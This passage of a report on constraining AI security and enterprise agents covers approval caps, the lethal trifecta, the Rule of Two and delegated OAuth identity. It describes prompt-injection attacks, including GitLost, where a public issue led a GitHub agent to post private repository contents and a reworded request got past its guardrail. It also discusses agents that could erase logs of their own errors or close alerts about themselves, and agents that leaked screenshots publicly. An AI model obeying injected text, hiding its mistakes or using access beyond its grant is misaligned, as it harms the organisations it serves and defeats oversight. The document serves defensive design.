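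Koutidis and colleagues also limited what the agent could do if an injection got through. The agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and supplies a target. Other software checks the target's format and builds the command. In a live test, the agent proposed 41 actions, all of which waited for a person's approval. In one, it took the target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected it. In four others, it proposed blocking an address when the expected response was to disable an account.

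A format check cannot detect that the agent has picked the wrong machine, such as the payroll server, because that machine's address is also valid. The organisation also needs a list of machines and accounts that the agent may never touch, kept where the agent cannot edit it.

Some injected text claims that a manager or a change request has already approved an action. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage networks, includes both false approvals and real ones. In the benchmark, a configuration change counts as approved only if the device, the change, the time window and the request number all match trusted records. A security agent needs the same rule, because a log entry saying that someone gave permission is only a claim by whoever wrote it.

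### Rules and logs that would reveal a mistake

An agent that can edit detection rules can weaken the organisation's defences without any bad intent. If someone asks it to reduce false alarms, the quickest way is to add exceptions to the rules that fire most. Each exception also hides any future attack that looks like the activity it exempts. In Canale's simulation, tuning the rules to suppress alerts that fired on normal activity improved results on familiar attacks, but lost two-thirds of the detections on attack types that the tuning had not covered. An exception, like a mailbox forwarding rule, stays in force after someone revokes the agent's credential.

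An agent can also make its own mistakes harder to find. If it isolates the wrong server, investigators will look in the log platform, but an agent that can change those logs might delete the evidence while freeing up storage. Records of the agent's actions should go to a separate store where entries can be added but can't be changed or deleted. Alerts about the agent's behaviour should also go to a person, since an agent that triages every alert could close the ones about itself.

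Gravwell sells a log platform whose AI agents cannot delete anything under any configuration, according to *Gravwell AI Security Agents Have One Hard Limit* (Smith, 2026). Customers can give the agents permission to create and modify items, and beyond these permissions Gravwell relies largely on instructions in the system prompt. David Fritz, the company's vice-president of research, said a model "can choose to ignore" such instructions. A ban on deletion is useful, but an agent that can modify a detection rule may still be able to rewrite it so that it never fires.

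### Is approval too slow?

The argument for letting agents act alone is that they can respond faster. An intruder who controls one laptop may reach others before anyone reads the alert. The agent in Koutidis and colleagues' test took 19 to 58 seconds from alert to proposed action, so waiting for a person's approval can easily account for most of the delay. Sasha Slankamenac of the software company Dariel told IT-Online that detecting an attack early achieves little if the response has to wait for manual approval. He would let an agent isolate a single endpoint with little or no approval, and suggests that an organisation might accept mistakes in 1% or 2% of such actions.

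Attackers' use of AI strengthens this case. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) warns that AI shortens the time between someone discovering a weakness and attackers exploiting it. It suggests that defenders could use AI to run several playbooks at machine speed during simultaneous incidents. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and reached systems at the AI company Hugging Face, the directorate called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but advised organisations to give them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

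The argument for limits is that a fast mistake can do as much damage as an attack. The models in Barnes's experiment contained things wrongly far more often than the 1% or 2% Slankamenac would accept. However, Barnes did not penalise models for failing to contain an attack, so the experiment cannot show whether waiting would have done more damage than the wrong containments did.

Both sides can give different answers for different actions. The *Opportunities* guidance calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" and would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Taken literally, these rules conflict, because isolating a laptop can be narrow, preapproved and reversible but still changes the laptop's state. A sensible reading is that people can approve a kind of action in advance if it affects little and someone can quickly undo it.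 Isolating one office laptop meets that test, but isolating a database server usually does not. A playbook that runs on twenty laptops at once may not meet it either, even if each step would on its own.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser, a security practitioner, has proposed a way of recording these decisions. His Security Autonomy Matrix, which he summarises for the training organisation SANS, is a table with one row for each security workflow in which an agent's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. It divides an agent's actions into five kinds (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each its own level of autonomy:

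- *Manual*: a person does all the work.
- *Advisory*: the agent recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- *Supervised*: the agent acts after a person approves.
- *Conditional*: the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- *Independent*: the agent acts alone, and a person reviews its actions afterwards.

Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing messages from people's mailboxes. At first, it might read mail on its own but need approval for each deletion, since a mistake could permanently destroy a legitimate message. If the agent moves messages to a quarantine instead, an administrator can restore them, and the organisation can let it handle routine removals alone. Making the action reversible is often better than arguing about how far to trust the agent.

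The agent's permission also has an expiry date, and the organisation can withdraw it sooner. Zeltser suggests it might do so if the agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. The organisation also reconsiders the permission after a significant change of model, because the agent's record comes from the old one.

The trigger counts only mistakes that someone notices, and people rarely notice that a message is missing if they never saw it. An organisation that uses the trigger should have someone check a random sample of quarantined messages each week. Zeltser also assumes that the agent can safely read every mailbox, which is too generous because mailboxes contain so much information and a phishing email can easily carry instructions for the agent. Microsoft offers a narrower starting point, an agent that classifies emails users have reported as phishing. To remove other copies of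 a reported message, an agent needs a tool that finds matching messages, but the tool doesn't have to show it anyone's other mail.

"Write access" is also too broad a category for security tools, because it covers both adding a note to an alert and disabling an employee's account. An organisation should set separate permission levels for these actions.

### Seven grants and their hourly caps

The table starts with the grants that are easiest to justify. The caps are suggested starting points for a medium-sized organisation.

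| Grant | What an error costs | Limit that fits | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and alerts | Secrets or personal data leak | Software that strips out secrets first, and no open web access | A maximum number of records per search |
| Annotate an alert | A false note misleads an analyst | The agent cites the records it relied on and cannot change them | None needed |
| Close an alert | An attack continues unseen | Only low-risk types that people have listed | A person rechecks 5% of closures |
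| Isolate one laptop | One person stops work | Office laptops only, and a person decides when to reconnect them | One per alert, five an hour |
| Disable an account | Someone loses access to everything, or a service stops | Ordinary staff accounts only, never those of administrators or programs | One per alert, two an hour |
| Change detection rules | Future attacks raise no alert | The agent proposes a change, and a person tests it on past attacks | None allowed without a person |
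| Delete logs | Evidence disappears | No grant; old logs expire on a fixed schedule | None allowed |

An agent that can only read and annotate still saves a lot of work. Slankamenac says an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement, and an agent can do much of that without changing anything. An organisation with security staff on duty day and night may not need to give an agent more access than this, but one with nobody on duty overnight has a much better reason to let it isolate a laptop.

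Rechecking 5% of the alerts an agent closes is enough to detect a persistent problem, though not every mistake. If an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and seven are real attacks, which is roughly AIDA's rate, a random sample of 50 has about a 30% chance of including at least one of them. Over five days, the chance rises to more than 80%.

An organisation can set its containment caps by working out how many mistakes it could undo. If two support staff can each restore four laptops an hour, they can reverse eight mistakes an hour between them, so a cap of five leaves them some time for other work. It also needs a daily limit, since five an hour adds up to 120 laptops a day.

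Ordinary software has to enforce the cap and count the machines and accounts affected by all the organisation's agents together. Otherwise, ten agents with a cap of five each could isolate 50 laptops in an hour. The design by Koutidis and colleagues similarly limits the number of actions per cycle and sets a waiting period before the same rule can trigger action against the same target again.

Attackers can try to exhaust the cap by triggering false alarms on five laptops before moving to a sixth. A fast-spreading infection can also exceed it. When the agent reaches the cap, the software should immediately call a person who can raise it or take over. The agent should keep collecting evidence in the meantime, since reading logs does not count toward the cap.

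## What changes when one agent can reach several systems?

The limits suggested so far for email, production and security tools each assume that the agent has no other access. An agent that reads logs is fairly safe without open web access, because it cannot send out what it finds. An agent that answers customers is fairly safe if its mailbox holds no private mail, because it has little to disclose. If one agent does both jobs, a stranger can email it an instruction to search the logs for passwords and reply with the results. This attack can work with both limits still in place, because the agent can now email out what it reads in the logs.

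A reviewer who approves one permission at a time will miss this, since each request looks reasonable. Two published rules test the combination instead.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out

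Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent into sending them private data if the agent can access that data, read the attacker's instructions, and send information out. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents the attack. He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

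The combination is easy to create by accident because a single tool can supply all three parts. A mailbox, for example, contains private data and strangers' messages and can send replies. Outbound channels are easy to overlook, as EchoLeak showed. Willison notes that suppliers have usually fixed such flaws by closing the outbound channel in their own product. But when a customer connects tools from several suppliers, one tool may provide the private data and another the outbound channel, and neither supplier can fix the combination.

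### A public issue and a private repository

*GitLost*, published by Sasi Levi in July 2026, describes how a stranger could obtain the contents of a private repository through GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an agent when something happens in a repository. The agent follows instructions that the repository's team has written in ordinary language. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents. The workflow his team attacked could read issues, post public comments in reply, and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

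1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, worded as a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting.
2. An automation assigned the issue to someone, which started the workflow.
3. The agent followed the request and fetched the README files of a public repository and a private one.
4. It posted both in a comment that anyone could read.

GitHub had guardrails against this. Levi tried variations of the request until he found that adding the word "Additionally" led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing. He writes that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, but this works only if the organisation has a workflow that an outsider's issue can trigger.

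Four months earlier, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had warned that a prompt-injected agent could put secrets into public issues and comments. It also describes a firewall that restricts the agent's internet access, but the firewall did not prevent this theft because the data was leaked through a comment, which the workflow had permission to post.

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration. I think the configuration matters more. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workflow cannot read other private repositories unless the organisation adds a token that permits it. The attack therefore requires someone to let one agent read both private code and text from strangers. The guardrail's failure made the attack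 possible, but a guardrail that can be bypassed by rewording is a poor reason to add such a token.

According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub has not issued a code fix. Noma proposed a documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when the article appeared. Organisations can close the route themselves. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* describes an `allowed-repos` setting that can confine the agent's GitHub tools to the repository where the workflow runs. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that shows the agent only content that meets a chosen level of trust. Neither measure changes what the token permits, so it is safer to remove the token from any workflow that strangers can trigger. Noma also recommends restricting what an agent may post publicly, especially in reply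 to issues (listed in IT Magazine's *GitLost*).

Some useful work needs access to several repositories. GitHub, for example, describes using an agent to automate documentation across repositories. Such an agent can keep its wide read access if only staff can start it and it reads only what staff wrote.

Noma demonstrated the attack on a repository under its own researcher's account. GitLost is therefore evidence that the attack works, but not that anyone has lost code to it. The demonstration closely resembles one Invariant Labs gave in May 2025 with GitHub's MCP server.

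### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

A new session starts without any text from earlier work. An agent that needs all three properties in the same session must not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the organisation must have another reliable way to validate them.

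"Change state" covers attacks that the trifecta leaves out, because the trifecta concerns data theft. For example, a stranger's email could lead an agent to delete a production database. The agent needs no outbound channel to do this, so it could pass Willison's test and still be open to the attack, whereas the Rule of Two would require supervision.

Meta uses an email agent to show how a developer can remove each property. The developer could let the agent read only messages from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal data.

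Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good step with "some faulty logic" and criticises the email example in particular. The example does have weak points, since a trusted sender can forward a malicious message and an attacker can take over a trusted sender's account. Meta's diagram, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes, labels every combination of two properties "Safe". This goes further than Meta's text, which warns that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and doesn't replace least privilege.

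Each pair can still cause harm:

- **A and B:** An agent that reads strangers' email but cannot act can still give its user a false summary, as in the phishing emails about a supplier's bank details. Meta counts misinformation as a less serious outcome, but a payment to the wrong account can be very costly.
- **A and C:** An agent that reads customers' messages and can cancel orders passes the test if nobody has classed the ordering system as sensitive. A stranger could still have it cancel everyone's orders. "Sensitive" therefore has to include any system where an unwanted change would do harm.
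- **B and C:** An agent with no untrusted content can make a destructive mistake. Nobody has reported that an outsider's text played any part in the deletion of PocketOS's database.

Microsoft (2026) is stricter about agents that read untrusted GitHub content in a deployment pipeline. It advises treating them as high-risk if they also have any one of the following: access to secrets, tools for reading files, or a way to communicate externally.

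Rob Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how many uses the trifecta restricts. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit its rule easily, such as background processes where stopping for human approval is disruptive. These restrictions are a real drawback, but that doesn't make the excluded combinations any safer.

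### Thirteen thousand screenshots and no attacker

A leak can also happen without an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub. Reviewers often want a screenshot showing that an interface change works, but GitHub accepts image uploads for a proposed change only through a browser, and coding agents work from the command line. Some agents put the images in public repositories instead.

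At one manufacturer, an agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records. When Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, the agent's stated reason for creating a public repository was that it could not attach the images to the private one.

These agents had private data and an outbound channel, but the leaks did not depend on untrusted content, so both rules would have allowed them. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames. Restricting only the company's GitHub organisation would not have stopped these leaks, because the agents could also use the developers' personal accounts. To prevent them, a company would need to run agents where those accounts are not signed in.

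### An incident assistant, one permission at a time

Suppose a company wants an assistant to deal with faults overnight. It grants four permissions, each of which would be defensible in an agent that did nothing else:

- read a shared mailbox where customers report faults
- send email from that mailbox to anyone
- read the log platform
- tell the deployment pipeline to release any version of the software that people have already reviewed

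Anyone can get text to this assistant by sending an email or by visiting the company's website, because the assistant reads the web server's log. It can read customers' correspondence and any passwords or personal details in the logs. It can also change what customers receive in the company's name and which version of the software they use.

A stranger could therefore send a fault report with instructions for the agent to reply with extracts from the logs. The pipeline accepts only reviewed code, but the stranger could also ask the agent to redeploy last year's version, which has a security hole that the company has since fixed, and then break in through that hole.

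The table shows what happens if the company withdraws one permission and leaves the other three in place.

| Permission removed | Harms that disappear | Harms that remain | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Theft of customers' mail, and attacks by email | Log entries can still trigger theft of log data, fraudulent emails or a harmful release | Matching customers' complaints to faults |
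| Read the logs | Theft of log data, and attacks through log entries | Emails can still trigger theft of customers' mail, fraudulent emails or a harmful release | Most of the diagnosis |
| Send email | Theft by email, and fraud in the company's name | A harmful release | Answering customers overnight |
| Release a version | A harmful release, whether an attack or a mistake causes it | Theft by email, and fraud in the company's name | Restoring the service while the engineer sleeps |

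Of the four removals, only removing sending breaks the trifecta. None is enough to satisfy the Rule of Two. The mailbox and the logs each supply both untrusted content and private data, and sending and releasing each count as property C, so removing any one of the four leaves all three properties in place.

The company could remove both actions. The assistant would then investigate the fault, draft a reply and recommend a repair, which would still save an engineer much of the work. An attacker could mislead the engineer but could not act directly.

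If the service has to recover overnight, the company can limit the two actions instead. The assistant could email only the on-call engineer and roll the service back only to the previous version. Ordinary software should allow the rollback only if errors have risen since the latest release, and never if that release fixed a security hole. An attacker cannot fake a rise in errors by email, but might cause one by flooding the service with faulty requests.

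### When agents pass work to one another

The company might split the assistant in two. A mail agent reads customers' messages and writes tickets, and a repair agent reads the tickets and the system logs and releases software. A stranger cannot write to the repair agent directly, but the mail agent may copy an instruction from the stranger's email into a ticket. A similar combination can occur without an attacker, as in one account of how Shane Mac's bank details reached his company's Slack.

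*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes using the agents' permissions to find such routes. Two agents "meet" if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can message each other. Parisel treats every messaging channel as two-way because even a reply to a delegated task can carry an injected instruction.

The method then measures how far apart the agents' permissions lie in the organisation. The distance between two different resources is *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D*+1)</sup>, where *D* is the depth in the hierarchy of the smallest unit containing both, and *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, a Finance data feed and an Engineering signing key share only the Operations division, one level below the top, so *D* is 1. With *F* at 1.75, the distance is about 0.22. For resources in two different Finance teams, *D* is 2 and the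 distance falls to about 0.05.

When two agents share a resource, the method finds the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. If that distance reaches a threshold the organisation has chosen, the method adds a link from the first agent to the second. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach through these links. For example, if the mail agent has a link to the repair agent, which can release software, the method treats the mail agent as able to release software too.

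In Parisel's example, one agent writes to a queue of signing authorisations, and another reads the queue and a release file. Authority over the queue can unlock the file. Each agent stays within the example's limit for a single agent, but the method flags the pair because one can authorise what the other accesses. It also flags cases where one agent supplies the evidence that another uses to decide on the first agent's request.

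The analysis assumes that the organisation has an accurate map of its resources, its agents' permissions and what each approval allows. Few organisations that struggle to audit their agents will have such a map. The method also ignores the order and timing of actions, and counts a route as a risk even if it has never been used. Parisel tested it only on an invented organisation with ten agents, and left the choice of thresholds and the accuracy of the warnings to future work.

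The distance measure could also miss the two-agent assistant. When agents are connected through a shared resource, the test for drawing a link leaves out what the second agent can change. If the tickets and logs belong to the same department, the distance may fall below the threshold, even though a stranger's email could lead to a harmful release. A lower threshold would catch this but would also flag more harmless pairs.

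If there are only a few agents, staff can trace the routes by hand. For everything an agent reads, they should identify who first wrote it, even if it came through other agents, and treat a ticket based on a stranger's email as untrusted. The company can then restrict what the mail agent passes on. If a ticket contains only a customer number, a time and a fault type from a fixed list, ordinary software can check each field, and the stranger's sentences never reach the repair agent.

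## Whose identity and permissions should an agent act under?

When the repair agent sends the pipeline a release request, the pipeline checks a credential and applies the permissions of the account linked to it. That account could belong to the on-call engineer, to the agent itself, or to several programs that share one password. The choice affects how much the agent can reach and whether anyone can later tell who was responsible.

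### Three ways for an agent to sign in

An organisation can let an agent use a person's login, either by giving it the password or by running it on a computer where that person is already signed in. With delegated access, the person instead approves a token that lets the agent act for them within certain scopes. An administrator can also give the agent its own identity, an account that no person uses.

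| | Borrowed login | Delegated token | Own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything the person can | The part of the person's access that the scopes cover | Whatever an administrator has granted the agent |
| What the log records | The person, as if they had acted | The person and the application, if the service records both | The agent, but not who asked it to act |
| The person changes job | The agent gains the new job's access, and keeps any old access that nobody removes | The agent's reach follows the person's, within the same scopes | Nothing changes |
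| The person leaves | The agent stops when someone disables the account, and so does any work that relied on it | The agent should stop, but someone has to check that its tokens no longer work | The agent carries on, possibly with nobody in charge of it |

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute NIST, warns that people now routinely give agents their personal and work credentials. This is a particular problem for payments and health records, where an organisation may have to prove who did what. Running an agent under a developer's account on the developer's computer has the same drawback, and also lets the agent read any credentials in local files, as the PocketOS agent did.

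The argument for a borrowed login is that it needs no setup and the agent can't do more than the person could. But the person may have a lot of access they would never use. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, points out in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that an employee may recognise that a permitted action is outside their responsibilities, but an agent can't be relied on to do so. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents deserve less trust than the people who use them. Both companies sell security products, but the experiments on overreach support these arguments.

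An agent with its own identity doesn't depend on one person's account, but it can easily keep running after everyone has stopped paying attention to it. Desai notes that a developer can create an agent inside an application without involving the team that manages identities, so the agent never goes through anything like the process for an employee joining or leaving. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends a register that gives each agent an owner, a list of permitted tools and one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. If a retired agent's entry is kept, investigators can still match old log records to it. The owner should also approve the agent again when it gains a tool, since a calendar assistant that acquires email access has a much wider reach even if nobody changed its code. But if registration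 is too burdensome, people will run agents without telling anyone.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that an agent doing a job for the business should act as itself. For example, an agent that sorts support tickets works across every customer's tickets and belongs to no single employee, so it needs read access to the queue and write access only to routing and labels. An agent that does a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity too, so that the log shows both names. Thakker would rule out borrowed logins.

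### How a delegated token works

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind most screens that ask a user to let an application access their account. It usually works like this:

1. The agent's application sends the user to the provider's sign-in page with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The user signs in there and approves the request. The application never sees the password.
3. The provider's *authorisation server*, which issues tokens, gives the application an *access token*, often valid for about an hour. It may also give it a *refresh token*, which lasts much longer.
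4. The application attaches the access token to each request, and the service checks that the token covers the action.
5. When the access token expires, the application uses the refresh token to get another one without asking the user.
6. If the user or an administrator revokes the grant, the server stops renewing it. Some services check access tokens without consulting the server, so the last one may keep working until it expires.

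A one-hour access token offers little protection if it is stored beside its refresh token, which Thakker calls "a long-lived secret by another name".

An application can narrow its access by requesting fewer scopes, but scopes are often too coarse, as with the mail permissions discussed earlier. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application request more specific permissions, such as permission to make one payment to one supplier, but it works only if the service can enforce those details.

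An application can also exchange one token for another under the RFC 8693 standard. If an assistant holds a token for a user's mail and calendar but now only needs to find a free afternoon, it can ask the authorisation server to exchange that token for one that works only on the calendar and expires after ten minutes. The new token can name the assistant as the *actor* alongside the user. Otherwise, the service can identify only the user, and its log has the same gap as with a borrowed login. The standard does not guarantee that the new token will be narrower. Matt Silverlock of the network company Cloudflare points out in *The Agent Access Model* that the server's own policy determines what it issues.

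The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules build on OAuth. In the revision of 28 July 2026, which Silverlock cites, they apply to MCP servers that an agent reaches over the web. They are optional, so an organisation should confirm that a server uses them before connecting an agent to it. A server that uses them checks OAuth tokens and can ask for a token with more scopes when a request needs them, so the organisation should also set the maximum scopes in advance. The June 2025 revision had already barred servers from passing an agent's token on to another service. The tool server, or the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, still has to limit which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, because the authorisation rules don't. A server on the user's own computer usually falls outside these rules and takes its credential from its settings, as in the GitHub example.

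### The Salesloft Drift theft

Most OAuth tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat assistant for company websites, held tokens that connected it to its customers' accounts on other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to take data from Drift's customers.

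According to Salesloft, the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Google's threat intelligence team found that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, starting by 8 August and continuing until at least 18 August. They searched the data for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords. On 9 August, they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

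Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. Google revoked the email integration's tokens around 28 August, after finding that the theft went beyond Salesforce. Google told reporters it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them, though it saw no sign of misuse. Customers had pasted some of the exposed secrets into support requests, so an attacker with access to a sales system could also get into unrelated systems.

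The attack did not rely on prompt injection or any other failure of the chat assistant, so a perfectly obedient model would not have prevented it. A customer could have limited the loss by giving Drift access only to the records a chat assistant needs. If the connected services supported it, Salesloft could have made the tokens harder to reuse with DPoP, a standard that requires each request to include a proof made with a secret key tied to the token. A stolen token is useless without that key, but DPoP would not have helped if the attackers had found the keys in the same place as the tokens.

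Shorter lifetimes would have helped only if they applied to the refresh tokens too. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines that cover token protection. An organisation can also ask each supplier how long its refresh tokens last and practise revoking one.

### One agent, two employees

An agent working for someone should be able to do only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. If *U*, *A* and *T* are their respective sets of permissions, then:

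permitted actions = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

The symbol ∩ means an action must be in every set. Thakker's rule for personal tasks uses the sets for the user and the agent. Silverlock adds a set for the task, then applies any further limits the data's owner imposes. How an organisation works out *T* is a separate problem.

Suppose a finance director and an accounts clerk use the same finance assistant. Each asks it for a report on the company's spending on suppliers and staff last month, which requires reading supplier invoices and payroll.

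| Action | Director (*U*) | Clerk (*U*) | Agent (*A*) | Task (*T*) | For the director | For the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read payroll | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Refused |
| Draft a payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused | Refused |
| Approve a payment | Yes | No | No | No | Refused | Refused |

The clerk gets a report on suppliers only, and the assistant should mention that the report leaves out staff costs. The director can approve payments herself but not through the assistant. Drafting a payment is not part of the task, so the assistant can't draft one for either of them, even if an invoice contains a hidden instruction to do so.

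Now suppose the assistant signs in to the payroll system with a *service account*, an account for programs, and uses the same one for everybody. The account needs access to payroll so that the director can get her report. But the payroll system checks only the account, so the clerk's request succeeds too. The rule no longer includes the user's permissions and becomes *A* ∩ *T*, which is the same for both employees. If other programs share the account, *A* also grows to include everything any of them needs.

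The assistant's developers could check each user's rank themselves, but they would have to copy the payroll system's rules and keep the copy up to date. They would also have to take the user's identity from the sign-in system, because a clerk could falsely tell the model that he is the director.

Correct permission checks may not prevent leaks when several people share a conversation with an agent. Silverlock describes an agent that summarises a discussion for Alice using revenue data that Bob isn't allowed to see. Bob then asks the agent a question. If it answers from the same summary, it leaks the data without making a new request that a service could refuse. He cites *CI-Work*, a 2026 benchmark of simulated office work, which found privacy violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The range is wide and the setting is simulated, so these figures are a poor guide to any particular product,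 but the problem is clearly not rare.

Silverlock doesn't believe anyone can yet build complete access control for agents shared by a group. An organisation can keep a separate session for each person, or limit the agent to what everyone in the group may see. The second option becomes less useful as the group grows, since adding one trainee to a channel could stop the agent from answering managers' questions there.

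### Passing authority to a sub-agent

An agent may give part of its task to another agent, called a *sub-agent*. The sub-agent should receive only the permissions its part requires, and never more than the first agent had for the task. For example, an engineer who can read the logs of every service asks an incident agent why a shop's checkout page is slow. The incident agent gets permission to read the checkout and payment logs and to propose a code change. It asks a sub-agent to search the checkout logs. The sub-agent can read only those logs, and only for ten minutes.

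With RFC 8693, the sub-agent's token can list the engineer as the user, the sub-agent as the current actor and the incident agent as an earlier actor. An investigator can then trace a log search back to the engineer. Without this record, Scott points out, the security team may know only that a service account read sensitive data, not who authorised it or why.

Under the standard, the names of earlier actors are for information only. A service that receives the token must base its access decision on the user, the current actor and the token's other main contents, such as its scopes. Recording the incident agent's name therefore does not restrict the sub-agent, so the authorisation server has to narrow the scopes at each exchange.

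Surapani and colleagues describe another method, *macaroons*, which are tokens whose holder can add restrictions but cannot remove them. The incident agent could add "checkout logs only" and an expiry time to its own macaroon and pass on the result without contacting a central server. However, the log service must be able to interpret these restrictions to enforce them.

In practice, a chain of agents can go wrong in several ways:

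- **The first agent forwards its own token.** The sub-agent then holds all of the first agent's permissions, and Thakker warns that attackers can steal the token at every step.
- **The sub-agent uses a broad account of its own.** The first agent can then get it to do things that neither the first agent nor the user has permission to do, which makes the sub-agent a confused deputy.
- **The new token outlasts the old one.** If an agent with five minutes left exchanges its token for one that lasts an hour, it has gained 55 minutes. The new token should expire no later than the one it came from.
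- **Data moves between agents with different access.** This may be how Shane Mac's bank details reached Slack. Narrower tokens would not have prevented it if each agent needed its own access.

A complete chain also does not show that the engineer at the start of it, who asked for a diagnosis, saw or approved the final action. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about requests such as "triage these tickets", which state a goal and leave the model to infer the steps. If an injected instruction led to one of those steps, the chain would still name the engineer. When an action needs someone's explicit consent, the organisation has to record that consent separately.

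### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems that other organisations can copy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed an NCCoE project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project would cover ways to tell agents from people, link an agent to the user it acts for, record its actions under its own identity, and track where its prompts and data came from.

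The concept paper suggests studying three uses, office work, security, and software development and deployment, which correspond closely to email, security tools and production systems. One of the standards it lists, SCIM, lets an organisation create, update and remove accounts across many systems at once, which could help with agents whose owners have left. But much of the paper consists of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

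The NCCoE received about 650 responses and has published a summary of them. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, described the feedback at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, though more favoured extensions. The concept paper had focused on organisations, but the NCCoE decided to include consumer uses as well. Consumer uses make the problem harder because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer.

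In October, a NIST team published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should be an accountable identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be logged in a record it cannot alter. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

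In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the project as potential and invited comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) Galluzzo (2026) described it as planned in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session that month. The final result will be a practice guide with example systems built in the NCCoE's laboratory. Organisations connecting agents today can follow NIST's principles, but they do not yet have a tested design to copy.

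### What Microsoft and Cloudflare propose

Microsoft, which sells one of the most widely used identity systems, advises giving each agent a permanent identity, a named owner and a written purpose. The agent normally holds a minimal role. If a task needs more access, it receives a temporary role that expires when the work ends. Logs should record the agent, its role, the action and any user it acted for, with a shared reference number that connects the steps across systems.

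Microsoft also recommends rehearsing how to shut an agent down, including how to cancel its tokens. This is especially useful when agents share credentials, because if ten agents use one password, the organisation cannot cut off a misbehaving one without interrupting the other nine.

In Cloudflare's proposal, written by Silverlock, a broker issues a new credential for each task. The credential names the agent, the task and the person the agent acts for, and it expires when the task ends. The software around the model holds the key needed to use the credential, so the model never sees the key and cannot reveal it. Silverlock presents this as a reference architecture and gives no measurements of how well it works. Cloudflare sells network controls of the kind the design requires.

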